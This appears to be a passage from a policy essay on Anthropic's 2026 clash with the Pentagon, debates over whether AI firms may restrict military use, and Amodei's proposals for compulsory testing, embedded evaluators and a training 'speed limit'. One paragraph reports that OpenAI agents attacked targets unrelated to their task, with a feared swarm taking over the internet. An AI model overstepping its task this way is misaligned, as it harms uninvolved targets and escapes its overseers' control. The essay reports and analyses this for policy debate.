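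The essays may still have had an unwanted effect, though the court cases offer little evidence of one. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argues that the labs spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and that the government then turned the comparison against Anthropic by accepting that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked but rejecting the labs as its guardians. In court, the appeals majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The same argument could apply to an overly restricted targeting computer. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to punish a critic. Neither explanation requires anyone in the Pentagon to have believed in AGI.

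### Whether a company can refuse

Even if the nuclear comparison did not cause the dispute, it might justify the government's side. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson objected that nobody had elected Amodei, while the Defense Department answers to an elected president. He argued that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons, a company that builds it and sets conditions for its use is creating a power that could rival the military. Thompson thought no state would tolerate such a power, so Anthropic could either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it. He conceded that current models were not yet that powerful.

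Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* reached the same conclusion from the idea that a state must have a monopoly on force. Americans may own guns, but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, and the AI industry expects its products to become more powerful than any bomb. The chief executive of a company with sole control of a superintelligence would be "the Emperor of Earth".

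I think this is a strong argument that a state may stop a company from keeping such a weapon, or regulate how it builds one, but a much weaker argument that a state may make the company supply it on any terms. For example, DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project but did not want to stay in the business. It left in 1946, and the government replaced it with General Electric. A product's importance also does not by itself give a president the right to seize it. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army could not fight without steel. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not given him that power.

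Wiblin (2026), who had long supported government oversight of AI, replied directly to Thompson. He accepted that powerful states tend to crush those who resist them, but pointed out that predicting this does not justify it. He also argued that a government that really believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would presumably make rules for all of them, go to Congress and worry about theft. Instead, the administration punished one company and accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had found intolerable from Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft both supported Anthropic's case in court.

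A better and more ordinary argument for the Pentagon came from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who said that even a clause against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Commanders do not want to discuss that with a supplier in the middle of a war. Wiblin agreed that this could be a good reason to end the contract and buy from someone else. Dean Ball, whom Noahpinion quotes at length, dislikes contract terms that dictate military policy. He thought that cancelling the contract was the rational response, but that the attempt to cut off Anthropic's other business was an attack on private property.

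A lab's refusal matters less when the state can buy a similar model elsewhere. Schneier on Security argued that the best models perform about equally well, and the Pentagon had a replacement for Claude within hours. A company that can be replaced this easily does not block a policy by refusing. If the three best labs all refused together and no other lab was close, their executives would be deciding what the American military could do, and Thompson's objection would apply fully. This is difficult for Amodei because Anthropic's grounds for refusing weaken as it gets closer to building a model no one can match.

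Anthropic's two limits also rest on different reasons. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a technical judgement that better models could overturn. Anthropic would then find it hard to explain why it will not help provide the military superiority that Amodei, its chief executive, wants democracies to have. The limit on domestic surveillance is easier to defend in Amodei's terms, because he wanted the lead to protect free societies, and watching Americans does nothing to hold back the Chinese army.

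A legal limit would avoid much of the problem, since Congress is elected and its rules would bind every supplier. Wiblin cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. This suggests that a bill might be popular, though it does not give Anthropic the authority to decide. In June Amodei proposed several such laws, and wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

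### The turn to regulation in 2026

In the same June essay, Amodei asked for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground unsafe aircraft. He had supported only transparency laws until then because, he said, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 which tests would catch the real dangers, and a premature law might have required a lot of useless paperwork. He now wanted compulsory tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government or private evaluators it authorised would run the tests, and the government could block a model that failed or take it off the market.

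Amodei wanted the power to block models limited to those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department showed why such limits were needed that month, when it sent a letter blocking two models worldwide without a published test, a stated threshold or a public explanation. The administration relied on a strained reading of export law to do this, so the practical choice may be between a blocking power with rules and one without, even for people who distrust the administration and see the letter as a reason to give it no such power.

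In September Amodei gave two reasons for going further and slowing the whole industry down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

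His plan had three parts. First, each lab would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, much as government supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. Labs in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help to do this, because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part.

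Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) adds Hassabis to the supporters. Two years earlier, Altman and Amodei had both told governments that America's lead was at risk and that the country had to build faster. Agreeing with an essay requires little of a company, though, and a company can support a limit on everyone while continuing at full speed until the limit exists.

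Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, especially under the direction of the company that was winning. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this wait a "speed limit" on AI that builds AI, and notes that Anthropic was already trying a 14-day version on itself. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by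 at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which suggests that one company can achieve little alone.

Amodei still rejected a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he still wanted to deny China chips. He welcomed a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The idea is unusual enough that the similarity may reflect his influence, but other people had also worked on it, and the accord advocated the steps without requiring them.

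David Sacks, Trump's adviser, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported. He had accused Anthropic of using fear to influence regulators before the plan existed, so his opinion cannot depend much on its details. But the details affect which developers would be at a disadvantage. If a round of tests cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to that of a $100 million run. A compute threshold would spare small companies, but a challenger just above it would carry the heaviest burden relative to its size. Open models are also at a disadvantage because their developers cannot recall them.

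The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because the leading lab would reach it first. If both labs have to wait 75 days, a rival that is three months behind will still be three months behind afterwards, or might catch up a little by learning from what the leader has released in the meantime. A company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to propose this, or to give the government a veto over its training runs a few months after the government had switched off its best models.

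Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh expects the debate to be about a federal floor, which states could build on, rather than the ceiling on state laws that OpenAI asked for in 2025. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.
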